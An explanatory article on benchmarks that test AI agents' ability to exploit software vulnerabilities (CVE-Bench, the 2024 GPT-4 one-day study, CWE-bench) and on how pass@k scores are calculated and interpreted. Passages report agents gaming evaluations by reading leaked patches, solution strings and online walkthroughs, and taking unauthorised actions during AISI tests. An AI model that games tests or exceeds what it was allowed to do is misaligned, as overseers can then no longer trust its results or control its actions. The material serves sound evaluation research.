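# Testing whether AI agents can exploit zero-day vulnerabilities: benchmark design and how to read pass@k scores

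## What a zero-day test of an AI agent is

A zero-day test of an AI agent is an experiment in which researchers give the agent a program with a security flaw, tell it nothing about the flaw, and record whether it breaks in. The program runs on an isolated machine so the attack harms no one, and the flaw is usually already public. Researchers repeat this on a collection of programs, called a benchmark, and report how often the agent succeeds on one try (pass@1) or at least once in five tries (pass@5). AI companies and governments use these tests to estimate what a model could do for an attacker. Whether the scores are a good measure of this depends on how researchers chose the programs, what they inadvertently revealed to the agent, and what they counted as breaking in.

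### Flaws, exploits and agents

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make it do what its makers did not intend. Many vulnerabilities come from coding mistakes, but configuration and design decisions can also cause them, according to *Vulnerability*, a reference page from CERT/CC, the security coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University. An exploit uses a vulnerability to produce an effect on the target, such as reading a file that should be out of reach. *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2024) defines exploiting a vulnerability as detecting it and then acting on it. (An LLM is a large language model.) So an agent tested without a description of the vulnerability must find it before attacking, and may fail because it looked in the wrong place, even if it could have carried out the attack.

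Once a flaw is public, it normally gets an entry in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Each entry has a number, a brief description and references to reports, according to MITRE, which edits the catalogue. If the software's makers are still active and willing, they write a patch, which is a change to the code that removes the flaw. A patch protects the people who install it, but it also gives attackers what Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, call "a roadmap to the bug", because they can compare the code before and after to see what changed.

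A few classes of flaw recur in the tests. In SQL injection, a web application pastes a visitor's input into a database command, so the visitor can write part of the command. Cross-site scripting lets an attacker plant a script on a site that then runs in other visitors' browsers. Cross-site request forgery makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user didn't intend. In privilege escalation, which is a result that several kinds of flaw can produce, an ordinary account gains rights reserved for a more powerful one. Outside the web, the important class is memory corruption, in which a program, typically written in C or C++, reads or writes memory it should not touch. This can cause anything from a crash to an attacker taking full control of the machine. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Google's review of the 90 zero-day vulnerabilities it saw attackers use in 2025, Charrier, Sadowski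 and colleagues (2026) put memory-safety problems at roughly 35% of the total.

The agent is a language model that acts in steps through tools such as a terminal or a browser. It issues a command, reads the result and decides what to do next. The scaffold is everything around the model, including the prompts, tools, documents, memory and any sub-agents. An agent evaluation tests the model and the scaffold together, as the definitions in Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reflect. The scaffold can affect results substantially. Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025) ran the same OpenAI model in three scaffolds on *CVE-Bench*, a benchmark of forty web vulnerabilities, and one scaffold did far worse than the other two.

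The sandbox is the isolated copy of the target. An attempt is one complete run on one task, from a fresh start, and the grader is the program or person that decides whether it succeeded.

### Unknown to whom?

In security, a zero-day vulnerability is a flaw unknown to those who could fix it, so they have had zero days to prepare. Specialists define the term differently. CERT/CC's *Improving Definitions of Common Terms* lists three definitions: neither the vendor nor the public knows of the flaw; the flaw becomes public before the vendor knows; or it becomes public before a fix exists. Google's team counts a flaw if attackers exploited it before a patch was publicly available. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, describes the flaw in a *zero day attack* only as "previously unknown", without specifying to whom.

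These definitions all concern what people know, but in most benchmarks "zero-day" describes what the agent knows. Zhu and colleagues use both meanings in their 2024 paper. The abstract defines zero-day vulnerabilities as ones "unknown to the agent ahead of time", while the background section defines them as unknown to whoever deploys the system. The flaws in the benchmark fit only the abstract's definition, since every one had a CVE number and a published description.

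"The LLMs aren't finding new vulnerabilities," the security writer Bruce Schneier wrote in *Using LLMs to Exploit Vulnerabilities* (2024). He explained that "zero-day" here meant that the models had not trained on the flaws. His commenters disagreed about this usage. One insisted that a zero-day is an unpublished vulnerability and that the researchers should not redefine it, while another replied that they had defined their term and could use it as they liked. The most useful comment was Clive Robinson's question, "How unknown?", because a model that has never seen a particular flaw may still have read thousands of pages about flaws of the same class.

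Human attackers also exploit new instances of known vulnerability classes, and doing so is not trivial. Zhu and colleagues give the example of server-side request forgery, in which an attacker induces a server to send requests it should not send. Security researchers had known about this class since at least 2011, and a decade later attackers used an instance of it against Microsoft in one of the largest hacks on record. A benchmark in the zero-day setting tests whether an agent can find a new instance of a known class, so its results do not show whether the agent can invent a new class.

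Some researchers now test agents on flaws that nobody knows about. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, argue that tests on known flaws make it hard to separate skill from memory, whereas a flaw that nobody had found cannot have been in the training data. However, such a test has no answer key. If the agent finds nothing, the program may be sound or the agent may be weak. Since nobody knows how many flaws there were to find, nobody can compute the percentage that the agent found. The results are also hard to publish. Carlini and colleagues could discuss fewer than 1% of their finds because the rest still had no patch.

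Benchmark builders usually simulate a zero-day by choosing flaws published after the model's knowledge cutoff (the date after which its training data is said to contain nothing), removing the description from the prompt, and keeping the agent from searching the web. The cutoff is meant to prevent contamination, which is the presence of a benchmark's answers in the training data. It works imperfectly because it relies on a date stated by the developer, and because information about a flaw can surface before the official announcement. For the Firefox flaws that Xiao and colleagues studied, the fix was typically in Mozilla's public code repository for 19 days before the release that delivered it to users. The protection also expires as newer models are trained. A flaw published in mid-2024 was new to the models of that spring but is no longer new to a model trained in 2026.

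In the one-day setting, by contrast, the agent gets a description of the flaw and sometimes the patch. This term also differs from its original meaning in security, where a one-day, or N-day, is a flaw that is already public but that many systems have not yet patched, regardless of what any agent has read about it.

### One task from start to finish

In an invented example, a free booking system for small hotels has a page where staff search for guests. In version 2.3, this page has an SQL injection flaw. Someone reports the flaw, the developers fix it in version 2.4, and the catalogue gains an entry with a two-sentence description.

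Benchmark builders first have to choose which flaws to include. For CVE-Bench, Zhu and colleagues considered entries published between 1 May and 14 June 2024, kept only those for free and open-source web applications, and dropped any flaw that was tied to one platform or that they could not reproduce. The hotel system's flaw met these criteria, which exclude flaws in routers or a bank's private software. This filtering can introduce selection bias, the error that arises when the tasks tested differ systematically from those a claim is about.

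Next they recreate the vulnerable system. They install version 2.3 in one container (a sealed-off software environment), put its database in another, fill it with made-up guest records, and add a table of secrets for the agent to steal. Someone then writes a reference exploit to prove that the flaw is present and the task is possible. For CVE-Bench, the set-up and exploit together took 5 to 24 hours of work per flaw. The exploit is worth the effort because it helps catch broken tasks, which Anthropic warns are the usual cause when a leading model scores zero over many attempts.

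The rebuild is also the first place where the answer can leak. If the builders copy in the project's version history, it may include the patch for version 2.4. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a November 2025 post by Hamin and Edelman from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes agents on a programming benchmark that read the project's history and found information from after the version they were given. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, CAISI discovered that its agents had come across a solution string left in a configuration file.

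The zero-day prompt contains the address of the booking system, some goals and some rules. The one-day prompt also includes the two sentences from the catalogue. A careless builder can leak the answer in the prompt too, for instance by naming the search page while explaining how the application works.

The agent then runs until it succeeds, gives up or exhausts its budget. CVE-Bench allowed 30 rounds of action per attempt. The main risk at this stage is that the agent finds the answer online. Because the flaw is public, an agent with a search engine can look up the entry, the patch or a write-up during the test, even if the flaw was published after the model's knowledge cutoff. CAISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5 solved three of Cybench's 40 puzzles using answers or walkthroughs from the web. In the *Background* section of the same post, CAISI reports that when the evaluation company Scale AI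 blocked a site that hosts many benchmarks, the performance of models with search tools fell by about 15%. Those tests involved answering questions rather than breaking into systems, but agents can look up answers in both.

A second reason to cut the internet connection is that agents with access sometimes take unauthorised actions. According to eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions involving Anthropic and OpenAI*, the UK's AI Security Institute ran 122 hacking evaluations with unrestricted internet access and the models' cyber safeguards switched off, and agents took 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of them.

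Grading can credit an agent that didn't exploit the intended vulnerability, or miss a real attack. In their 2024 experiment, Zhu and colleagues read the agents' transcripts by hand, which is slow and depends on the reader's judgement. CVE-Bench instead uses a program to check the state of the target, such as whether the secret table reached the collection point, whether the administrator's account logged in, and whether the site is still up. The program doesn't check how the agent produced these effects. CAISI, using its own version of CVE-Bench, found several tasks in which models produced the required effect without the intended vulnerability. In one case, a model overloaded a server that it was supposed to bring down through a specific flaw. The program also gives no credit for a real attack whose effect is not on its list.

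Scoring is less clear when the agent breaks into the hotel system through a different real flaw, say in the login page. One of the agents in the 2024 experiment exploited a cross-site scripting flaw that was not the one in the catalogue. In CVE-Bench, one scaffold scored higher without the vulnerability descriptions than with them, because it found easier flaws than the ones described. Such cases are successes if the test is meant to measure whether the agent can break into the application. If it is meant to measure whether the agent can find the flaw that earned the CVE entry, they are not, and counting them makes the score depend partly on how many other exploitable flaws the old software has. Xiao and colleagues count a Firefox exploit only if it works on the vulnerable version and fails on the patched one. That rule may be too strict for a zero-day test, since it can reject a genuine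 discovery.

Last, the builders reset everything between attempts, because estimates such as pass@5 require each attempt to start fresh. Suppose the first attempt altered the hotel's database but did not count as a success for some other reason. If the second attempt starts with that database, the grader may credit it with damage it did not do, or the agent may find the application already broken.

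### What the agent learns anyway

Even without a description of the vulnerability, the agent knows or can infer that there is one to find. The zero-day prompt that Zhu and colleagues print for CVE-Bench asks for "potential vulnerabilities", then tells the agent not to stop until it has carried out one of eight attacks. An attacker looking at a real hotel's website has no such assurance and has to decide when to give up and try another target.

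The eight goals also give the agent information. They range from making the site unresponsive to logging in as the administrator, and the prompt supplies the administrator's username and the name of the table to steal. The examples in the paper list the same eight goals for every program, so the list does not reveal which one will work, but it rules out many other things an attacker might waste time on. Some prompts give more specific hints. One, for an online-teaching application, casts the agent as an instructor and provides an instructor's account and password, which strongly suggests where to begin. In the 2024 experiment, the prompts varied by flaw so that each agent had what its attack required, such as a user account.

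A real attacker can use a search engine and read the software's manual, but the isolated agent often can do neither. The zero-day setting is therefore easier than a real attack in some respects, because the agent gets a few hints, and harder in others. The balance differs between benchmarks.

The guarantee that a flaw exists is the hint that matters most, because it prevents a benchmark from testing whether an agent reports flaws that don't exist. Every target in CVE-Bench and the 2024 set is vulnerable, so an agent loses nothing by assuming that each one has a flaw. Anthropic advises evaluators to include cases where a behaviour should not occur alongside cases where it should. When Carlini and colleagues pointed agents at current software, which was not guaranteed to contain a flaw, they allowed the agents to answer that no bug exists.

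## How pass@1 and pass@5 are calculated and what each one means

After the grader marks each attempt as a success or failure, researchers usually summarize the results as pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, averaged over the tasks. Researchers first used pass@k to evaluate models that write code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced OpenAI's Codex model and gave the formula that is now standard.

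### The formula

Suppose an agent makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed. The estimate for that task is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n. C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts that all failed, and it is zero if there are fewer than k failures. The fraction is therefore the chance that k attempts picked at random from the record contain no success, and one minus the fraction is the chance that they contain at least one. The benchmark's score is the average of these estimates over all tasks.

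For example, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a simulated industrial control system called Cooling Tower. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, Anthropic's model solved it in three out of ten attempts, so pass@1 is 30%. Of the 252 ways to pick five of those attempts, 21 contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%. The headline is true in terms of pass@10, which is 100% because at least one of the ten attempts succeeded.

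Chen and colleagues made 200 attempts at each of their 164 programming problems and reported pass@k for values of k up to 100. Making many more attempts than k gives a steadier estimate. But an attempt by a security agent can cost several dollars, so researchers tend to make few, often no more than k.

With exactly five attempts per task, the formula for k = 1 reduces to c/5, and the average over tasks is the share of all attempts that succeeded. For k = 5, there is only one way to pick five attempts out of five, so a task scores 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise. Pass@5 is then the share of tasks that the agent solved at least once.

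This makes pass@5 a coarse measurement. An agent with a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt will fail all five attempts about 59% of the time and score nothing for that task, but a single success earns full marks. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) point out in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that observing no successes does not establish that the chance of success is zero.

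The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises evaluators who enter the number of test cases that a single program passed into the formula, as though each test case were a separate attempt. CVE-Bench counts an attempt as successful if it carries out any one of eight attacks, so treating those attacks as eight attempts would be the same mistake.

### Two benchmarks with the same pass@1

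An agent can have a pass@1 of 20% on two ten-task benchmarks and a different pass@5 on each. Suppose that on the first, the agent always solves two of the tasks and never solves the other eight. Its pass@5 is 20%, and so is its pass@500. On the second, the agent has a 20% chance of solving each task on every attempt. The chance of failing five times in a row is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%, so its pass@5 is about 67%.

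The formula 1 − (1 − pass@1)^k gives the correct pass@k only when all tasks are equally hard for the agent. When difficulty varies, it overestimates pass@k, because many of the extra attempts go to tasks the agent would have solved anyway or will almost never solve. The formula gives 67% for both benchmarks, which is correct for the second but far too high for the first.

*The Retry Tax* (Huang, 2026) gives a less extreme case. Half the tasks have a 90% chance of success and half have a 10% chance, so pass@1 is 50% and pass@2 is 59%. If every task had a 50% chance, pass@2 would be 75%. For two attempts, this gap always equals the variance of the tasks' success chances, which here is 0.4 squared, or 16 percentage points. The formula for the gap is more complicated for larger k, but unequal tasks still lower the score. The curve 1 − (1 − p)^k flattens as p rises, so its average over unequal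 tasks is lower than its value at the average p.

The shortcut is thus an upper limit only on the average pass@5 that an agent with given chances of success would get over many repetitions of the whole test. Any one repetition can land above it. For example, if the ten successes in fifty attempts on the second invented benchmark happened to fall one on each task, the measured pass@5 would be 100%.

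Chen and colleagues warn that the same shortcut gives an underestimate, on average, when it is applied to the measured success rate on a single task. For Cooling Tower, it would give 83% instead of 92%. Pooling unequal tasks causes an overestimate, and that error can be much bigger. Following Milletarì and Kundu's instruction to apply the formula to each task's counts and then average the results avoids both errors.

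### How far apart the scores are in practice

*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) gave eleven agents four attempts at each of 250 tasks. CWE stands for Common Weakness Enumeration, a catalogue of types of flaw. Each task consists of a real open-source project into which the researchers have inserted vulnerabilities, plus a description of the system and the threats it faces. The description omits the type of flaw, its location and the number of places where it occurs. The agent has an hour to find and repair everything, and passes only if the researchers' exploits no longer work and the project's normal functions still do. The benchmark tests defence, so a high score is evidence that an agent can repair software, not that it can break into it. The results are still a good illustration of pass@k because the paper includes the counts behind its percentages.

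The best agent, which runs Claude Opus 5.5, has a pass@1 of 67.1% and a pass@4 of 79.2%. Of the 250 tasks, it solved 132 on all four attempts, 66 on only some attempts, and 52 on none, so the number of attempts made a difference only on the 66 with mixed results. If all the tasks were equally hard for it, a pass@1 of 67.1% would give a pass@4 of about 99%, with roughly three tasks left unsolved.

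The table gives the results for three of the agents. The column for all four attempts follows from the published counts.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@4 | Solved on all four attempts | Mean cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.1% | 79.2% | 52.8% | $1.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.2% | 72.8% | 55.2% | $3.87 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.6% | 73.6% | 36.8% | $0.04 |

### Does an attacker need only one success?

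Zhu and colleagues made pass@5 the primary metric of their 2024 experiment because an attacker needs only one successful attempt to exploit a system, however many others fail. Their team of GPT-4 agents scored 18% on pass@1 and 42% on pass@5, so the choice of metric affects how capable the agents seem.

The argument assumes that a failed attempt has no consequences, which is true in a sandbox. On a live system, a failed attempt might set off an alarm, lock an account or crash the server, and the attacker may not get another try. AISI acknowledges that the simulated networks on which it tested Claude Mythos Preview had no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would trigger alerts, so it could not say whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

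Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of success per attempt, and half of its failures lead the defenders to shut it out for good. It gets a second attempt only if the first one failed (80%) and went unnoticed (50%), which happens 40% of the time. Its chance of succeeding within five attempts is then 20% + 8% + 3.2% + 1.3% + 0.5%, or 33%, compared with 67% if defenders never shut it out. The figure of one half is made up, and a sandbox test can't measure the true one. Some evaluators have started to score caution directly. *StealthBench* (2026) reports a "safe success rate", which counts a solved task only if at least two of three language models also judge that the agent worked stealthily.

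However, an attacker can often fail in private, where no defender is watching. Anyone can install a free hotel booking system on their own computer, attack it a hundred times, and then use an exploit that worked there against a real hotel. This largely restores the argument for using pass@5 for open-source software, which is all that CVE-Bench and the 2024 experiment cover, provided that the hotel has set up its system in much the same way as the attacker's copy. It doesn't apply to a bank's private software, because the attacker has no copy to practise on.

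Unlike sandboxes, live systems also aren't reset between attempts. This can hurt the attacker if the first attempt crashes the server, but it can help if an account the agent created on its first attempt still exists on its second. A human attacker would also remember what had already failed. Huang's analysis covers only what he calls static retries, in which the agent starts again from the original prompt and learns nothing from the previous failure. Pass@5 rests on the same assumption, so it may understate what a persistent attacker could do in five tries.

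Pass@k also assumes that someone can identify which attempt succeeded. Chen and colleagues describe it as the result of letting an oracle pick the best of k samples. In their tests, a version of Codex solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample each. With 100 samples each, it solved 77.5% when they used the unit tests to pick a sample, but only 44.5% when they picked the sample to which the model had assigned the highest average probability.

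Attackers can usually tell which attempt worked more easily than programmers can. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues call offensive success "self-certifying" because a working exploit is its own proof. For example, an attacker who has logged in as the administrator knows the exploit worked. Success is less obvious when a planted script runs later in someone else's browser. The problem is serious for defenders, because a company that runs a repair agent four times has four patches and no answer key. It benefits from the 79.2% on CWE-bench only if its own tests can identify a patch that works.

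Finally, the argument holds only if the attacker wants this particular target, and many attackers would accept any hotel. In Huang's example with 90% and 10% tasks, a task the agent has failed once is probably a hard one, and the chance of solving it on the second attempt is only 18%, compared with 50% for a fresh task. An attacker who doesn't care whom they hit should therefore move on after a failure, and pass@1 describes their prospects better than pass@5.

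### Reach, reliability and cost

Pass@5 measures how many of these targets the agent can break into, given five tries and a way to recognise success. Pass@1 is how often a single attempt succeeds on average. A large gap between them means the agent can break into some targets, but not reliably.

The usual estimate of cost per success is also based on pass@1. Zhu and colleagues divided their average cost of $4.39 per run by the 18% success rate and got $24.40 per successful exploit. This is correct as an average over all runs, but it counts repeat break-ins to the same application as separate successes, even though an attacker gains little from breaking in again.

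On the first invented benchmark, dividing 1 by pass@1 gives five attempts per success. But an attacker who gives every target up to five attempts, and moves on once one works, would need far more. The two easy targets take one attempt each and the eight impossible ones take five each, which makes 42 attempts for two break-ins, or 21 per break-in. On the second benchmark, the same policy does take five attempts per break-in.

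Huang calculated this effect from recorded runs of OpenHands, a coding agent, using GPT-5 on 500 programming tasks. With one attempt per task, the agent completed 59.7% of them at $0.70 per completed task. With up to four attempts, it completed 70.0% at $1.32 per completed task. The additional tasks cost much more than this average, at about $3 for each one completed on a second attempt and about $10 for each one completed on a fourth.

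### Variants of pass@k

Pass^k measures reliability as the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed it for customer-service agents, because a customer whose request fails isn't helped if another attempt would have worked. If c of n attempts at a task succeed, the estimate is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of possible sets of k attempts that contain only successes. In the paper's tests, OpenAI's GPT-4o handled about 61% of retail requests on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was about 25%. *BC-Bench* (2026), a programming benchmark with five runs per task, explains that when n equals k, pass^k is the share of tasks that the agent solved every time.

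The gap between pass@k and pass^k can become very large as k grows. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks. Kimi-K3 had the highest pass@20, at 93.89%, but its pass^20 was 17.60%. Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^20, at 47.53%. The ranking also changes on CWE-bench, where Claude Opus 5.5 is ahead of GPT-6 Astra on pass@1 and pass@4, but GPT-6 Astra solved more tasks on all four attempts.

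An attacker seldom needs to succeed every time, so pass^k matters little for estimating the threat, but it is important to a company that wants an agent to check every new release of its software.

Another variant pools partial results across runs. *xOffense* (2025) describes an agent for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. One of its metrics counts a sub-task, such as detecting a vulnerability, as complete if the agent completed it in at least one of five runs. This resembles pass@5 but supports a weaker conclusion. If one run completes the first and second steps of a three-step attack and another completes the first and third, the pooled score is three out of three, although no single run completed the attack. A best-of-three score, which some exploit benchmarks use, avoids this problem because it comes from a single run.

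### Why scores from different tests rarely compare

For the same agent on the same tasks, pass@5 can't be lower than pass@1 and is usually higher, so comparing one agent's pass@5 with another's pass@1 unfairly favours the first. If the researchers published the number of attempts and successes for each task, a reader can compute both agents' scores at the smaller k, but five attempts per task are not enough to calculate pass@10.

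The choice of k can also determine whether a comparison finds a difference between models. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after additional training on business tasks. The trained version was clearly better on pass@1, but the difference was no longer statistically significant at k = 5, and the two were almost indistinguishable at k = 20. This suggests that the training mostly made the model more dependable on tasks it could already solve. Developers can also tune an agent for one score at the expense of another. Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. The higher setting helps with many attempts because varied attempts are more likely to include a success.

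Comparing models at the same k can also be unfair, because the price of an attempt varies between models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash narrowly beats GPT-6 Astra on CWE-bench at pass@4, but one attempt with GPT-6 Astra costs as much as about 97 with DeepSeek. An attacker or defender with a fixed budget could therefore make far more attempts with DeepSeek, which a pass@4 comparison doesn't take into account.

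Four attempts are too few to show what the other 93 would add. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied repeated attempts at solving mathematics problems and at getting models to comply with harmful requests. On each individual task, the failure rate fell exponentially with the number of attempts. Averaged over a whole benchmark, it usually fell far more slowly, because a few tasks with tiny success chances remained unsolved long after the rest. The exception was Llama 3 8B, which complied with every harmful request within the permitted number of attempts. So how much extra attempts help depends on how many nearly impossible tasks a benchmark contains, and a handful of attempts per task cannot distinguish those tasks from impossible ones.

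One attempt can involve very different amounts of work. CVE-Bench stops an agent after 30 rounds of action, while CWE-bench stops it after an hour. An agent with a generous budget can fail and try another approach within the same attempt. In one attempt that Zhu and colleagues describe from their 2024 experiment, the planning agent sent its cross-site scripting specialist to the same website three times, and the specialist reached the intended flaw on the third. Their scoring counts this as one success in one attempt. A benchmark that made each try a separate attempt, with a fresh start, would have recorded two failures and one success.

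## The 2024 test that removed the vulnerability description

Fang, Bindu and colleagues published an early comparison of the one-day and zero-day settings in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (April 2024). They tested an agent running OpenAI's GPT-4 on a small set of 15 real vulnerabilities. They reported that it exploited 13 (87%) when it had the public description of each flaw, and one (7%) when it didn't.

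A difference of twelve flaws out of fifteen is too large to be luck, but its cause is less clear. A description can tell an agent where a flaw is, suggest how to exploit it, or give it terms for a web search.

### The experiment

Fourteen of the flaws came from the CVE catalogue. The fifteenth, which involves how web shops handle simultaneous database requests, came from a 2017 academic paper. All were in open-source software, including web applications, a container tool and Python packages, and eight were rated high or critical in severity.

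The agent consisted of 91 lines of code around a single model, with no sub-agents. It could browse websites, use a terminal, edit files, run code and see web search results. The researchers judged by hand whether it had succeeded.

The 87% is a pass@5 score, and the agent's pass@1 was 40%. If the agent made exactly five attempts at each flaw, 30 of its 75 attempts succeeded, and it failed in 35 of 65 attempts even on the 13 flaws it could exploit. Shanchieh Yang, who directs research at the Rochester Institute of Technology's cybersecurity institute, told Gregory (2024) that 87% was an overstatement, partly because it depended on the number of tries. Fang and colleagues published the 40% in their results, but their abstract gives only the 87%.

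The 7% must also be a pass@5 score, since the researchers compare it with the 87% and confirm that the agent exploited one flaw. They give no pass@1 for this condition. With five attempts per flaw, it would be between 1.3% (1 success in 75 attempts) and 6.7% (5 in 75).

The paper's claim that the agent is cheaper than a human expert depends on the vulnerability description. An average run cost $3.52, or $8.80 per exploit at a 40% success rate, compared with an estimated $25 for half an hour of an expert's time. If runs without the description cost about the same, even the most favourable pass@1 of 6.7% would mean a cost of about $53 per exploit.

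The comparison with other tools has a similar problem, because vulnerability scanners don't read a description of the flaw before they start. Two open-source scanners, ZAP and Metasploit, found none of the flaws, although the researchers couldn't run them on some of the targets. Daniel Kang, one of the paper's four authors, said in an email quoted in Slashdot's *GPT-4 Can Exploit Real Vulnerabilities By Reading Security Advisories* that GPT-4 could carry out exploits that such scanners cannot find. It is fairer to compare the scanners with the agent that had no description either, which succeeded on one flaw.

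### Finding the flaw and exploiting it

The agent without a description had to find the flaw before exploiting it, so Fang and colleagues also measured how often it identified the right one. Within five attempts, it identified five of the fifteen flaws (33.3%) and exploited one of those five.

The researchers concluded that finding a vulnerability is harder than exploiting it. The ten flaws that the agent never found support this, but the four it found and failed to exploit are harder to explain. With descriptions, the agent exploited 13 of 15 flaws. If finding them had been the only obstacle without descriptions, it should have exploited about four of the five it identified, but it exploited only one. The description must have helped with exploitation too, perhaps by supplying a detail that the agent couldn't work out for itself. The agent may also have recognised the right flaw without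 knowing exactly where it was, or had little room left to attack after searching.

The agent doesn't seem to have searched for long without the description. It averaged 21.3 actions per run, compared with 24.3 when it had the description, even though the task without it was bigger. Fang and colleagues suspected that the limit on how much text GPT-4 could handle at once was partly responsible, and suggested adding a planner and sub-agents. A follow-up from the same research group tested this idea with a team of GPT-4 agents.

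Memory doesn't explain the results well. Eleven of the fifteen flaws became public after GPT-4's knowledge cutoff of 6 November 2023, and the agent exploited nine of those eleven (82%) when given their descriptions. It also exploited all four older flaws, but if its two failures had been distributed at random among the fifteen flaws, both would have been in the newer group about half the time. The researchers offered other explanations for the two failures. The agent couldn't operate one application's menus, and the detailed description of the other flaw was in Chinese, while the prompt was in English.

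The paper reports that the agent identified 55.6% of the post-cutoff flaws when it had no descriptions. That figure matches five out of nine, but it doesn't fit the full set of eleven post-cutoff flaws, where five would be 45.5% and six would be 54.5%. The researchers may have counted only the nine that the agent had exploited with a description. If so, all five flaws it identified were new to the model, and it identified none of the four that it could have read about in training. Four is a very small group, but memorisation would produce the opposite pattern.

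### What the agent could look up

According to Dark Reading's *GPT-4 Can Exploit Most Vulns Just by Reading Threat Advisories*, the agent relied only on the security advisories, but its tools included web search results. The security specialist Chris Rohlf made the agent's access to search results his main objection in a reply of 21 April 2024.

In *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Rohlf (2024) found public exploits for eleven of the flaws, though not necessarily the same eleven that came after the cutoff. The official US vulnerability database linked to each exploit, and that link was often the first Google result. Most of the exploits were only a few lines long, and one, for a leaked key, was little more than a web request. Rohlf concluded that GPT-4 was probably retrieving and adapting existing code, which is useful automation but doesn't show that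 it can write an exploit from a description.

Rohlf also gave GPT-4 a single description with no web access, and it failed because the description lacked a detail that the public exploits contained. This is weak evidence about the agent, which had tools, a target to experiment on and five attempts, but it shows that a public exploit can contain a necessary detail that the description leaves out.

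Copying the public exploits Rohlf found can't explain all of the agent's successes, because Rohlf found exploits for only 11 flaws and the agent exploited 13. There may have been others online. One of the agent's failures also suggests that access to an exploit wasn't enough. The agent failed on the flaw described in the Chinese advisory, even though Rohlf thought the advisory contained an exploit that was easy to extract and found that GPT-4 could explain the text well.

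The objection is more serious for the comparison between the two conditions. Fang and colleagues describe the second condition as the same agent without the CVE description, which suggests that it kept its search tool and could look for public exploits in both conditions. With the description, the agent would know which vulnerability to search for, instead of having to search for any vulnerability in the application. Some of the fall from 13 to one could therefore come from losing a good search query, and the experiment has no condition that separates this effect from the value of the description itself. Running the agent with the description but without web search would have separated the two.

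The transcripts could also show how often the agent copied, but the researchers didn't release them or their code. Rohlf complained that this made the result impossible to check, and that the paper didn't establish whether the agent could read the vulnerable source code. Yang also complained about the missing code, and told Gregory that as a reviewer he would reject the 87% claim for generalising too much.

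Fang and colleagues do not appear to have answered Rohlf directly. They had already explained in their paper that OpenAI asked them not to publish the prompts, which they offered to share on request. Kang responded to a different suggestion, that the public should have less access to vulnerability information because the agent did so badly without it. "I personally don't think security through obscurity is tenable," Kang said, as ZeroSecurity reported.

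Rohlf's broader conclusion, that there was little evidence language models could exploit complex or novel vulnerabilities, is out of date. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan (2026) gave two agents a flaw that had no public exploit. The flaw was in QuickJS, a program that runs JavaScript, and both agents developed working exploits by reading the source code, debugging, and trial and error. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had built working exploits for 8 of 18 recently patched Firefox flaws without human help. These results don't show what GPT-4 was doing in April 2024, so the objection to that experiment still holds.

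### How much a description gives away

Even without the search problem, the gap between the two conditions would measure how much one particular set of descriptions helps the agent. The entry for the invented hotel booking system might mention only an SQL injection flaw in version 2.3, or it might add that the flaw is in the guest search field on the staff page. Removing the more detailed description deprives the agent of much more information, so the gap should be larger even though the flaw and the agent are the same.

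The way Fang and colleagues chose vulnerabilities probably widened the gap. They left out those they couldn't reproduce, citing vague CVE descriptions as one reason they couldn't. The vulnerabilities that remained would tend to have better descriptions than the catalogue as a whole.

*A Systematic Study on Generating Web Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts Using Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) mainly varies how much information the models receive. The researchers asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 to write exploits for 100 web vulnerabilities and ran the exploits by hand. They first gave the models only the vulnerability description, then added the patch, and finally added the complete files that the patch had changed.

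| Information given | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Description | 8% | 8% |
| Description and patch | 13% | 20% |
| Description, patch and affected files | 21% | 34% |

The eight flaws that the models could exploit from the description alone had unusually helpful descriptions. Three included explicit details of how to exploit the flaw. The other five clearly identified the cause, such as the vulnerable component and parameter, and the software had no further defences. The models tied on descriptions alone but were 13 percentage points apart with the files.

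The 8% was measured under stricter conditions than the 87% from 2024, so the gap doesn't show that the earlier agent was ten times better. Zhao and colleagues counted a flaw as exploited only if all three of a model's attempts worked, whereas Fang and colleagues required one success in five. The models in Zhao's test also had to write the exploit without exploring the application first. In more than 80% of the failures, the models lacked information about how to get from a public page to the vulnerable code, which an agent with a browser could have looked for. When the researchers supplied the relevant code and then added worked examples, step-by-step prompts and feedback, success rose to 68% for GPT-4o and 72% for DeepSeek-R1.

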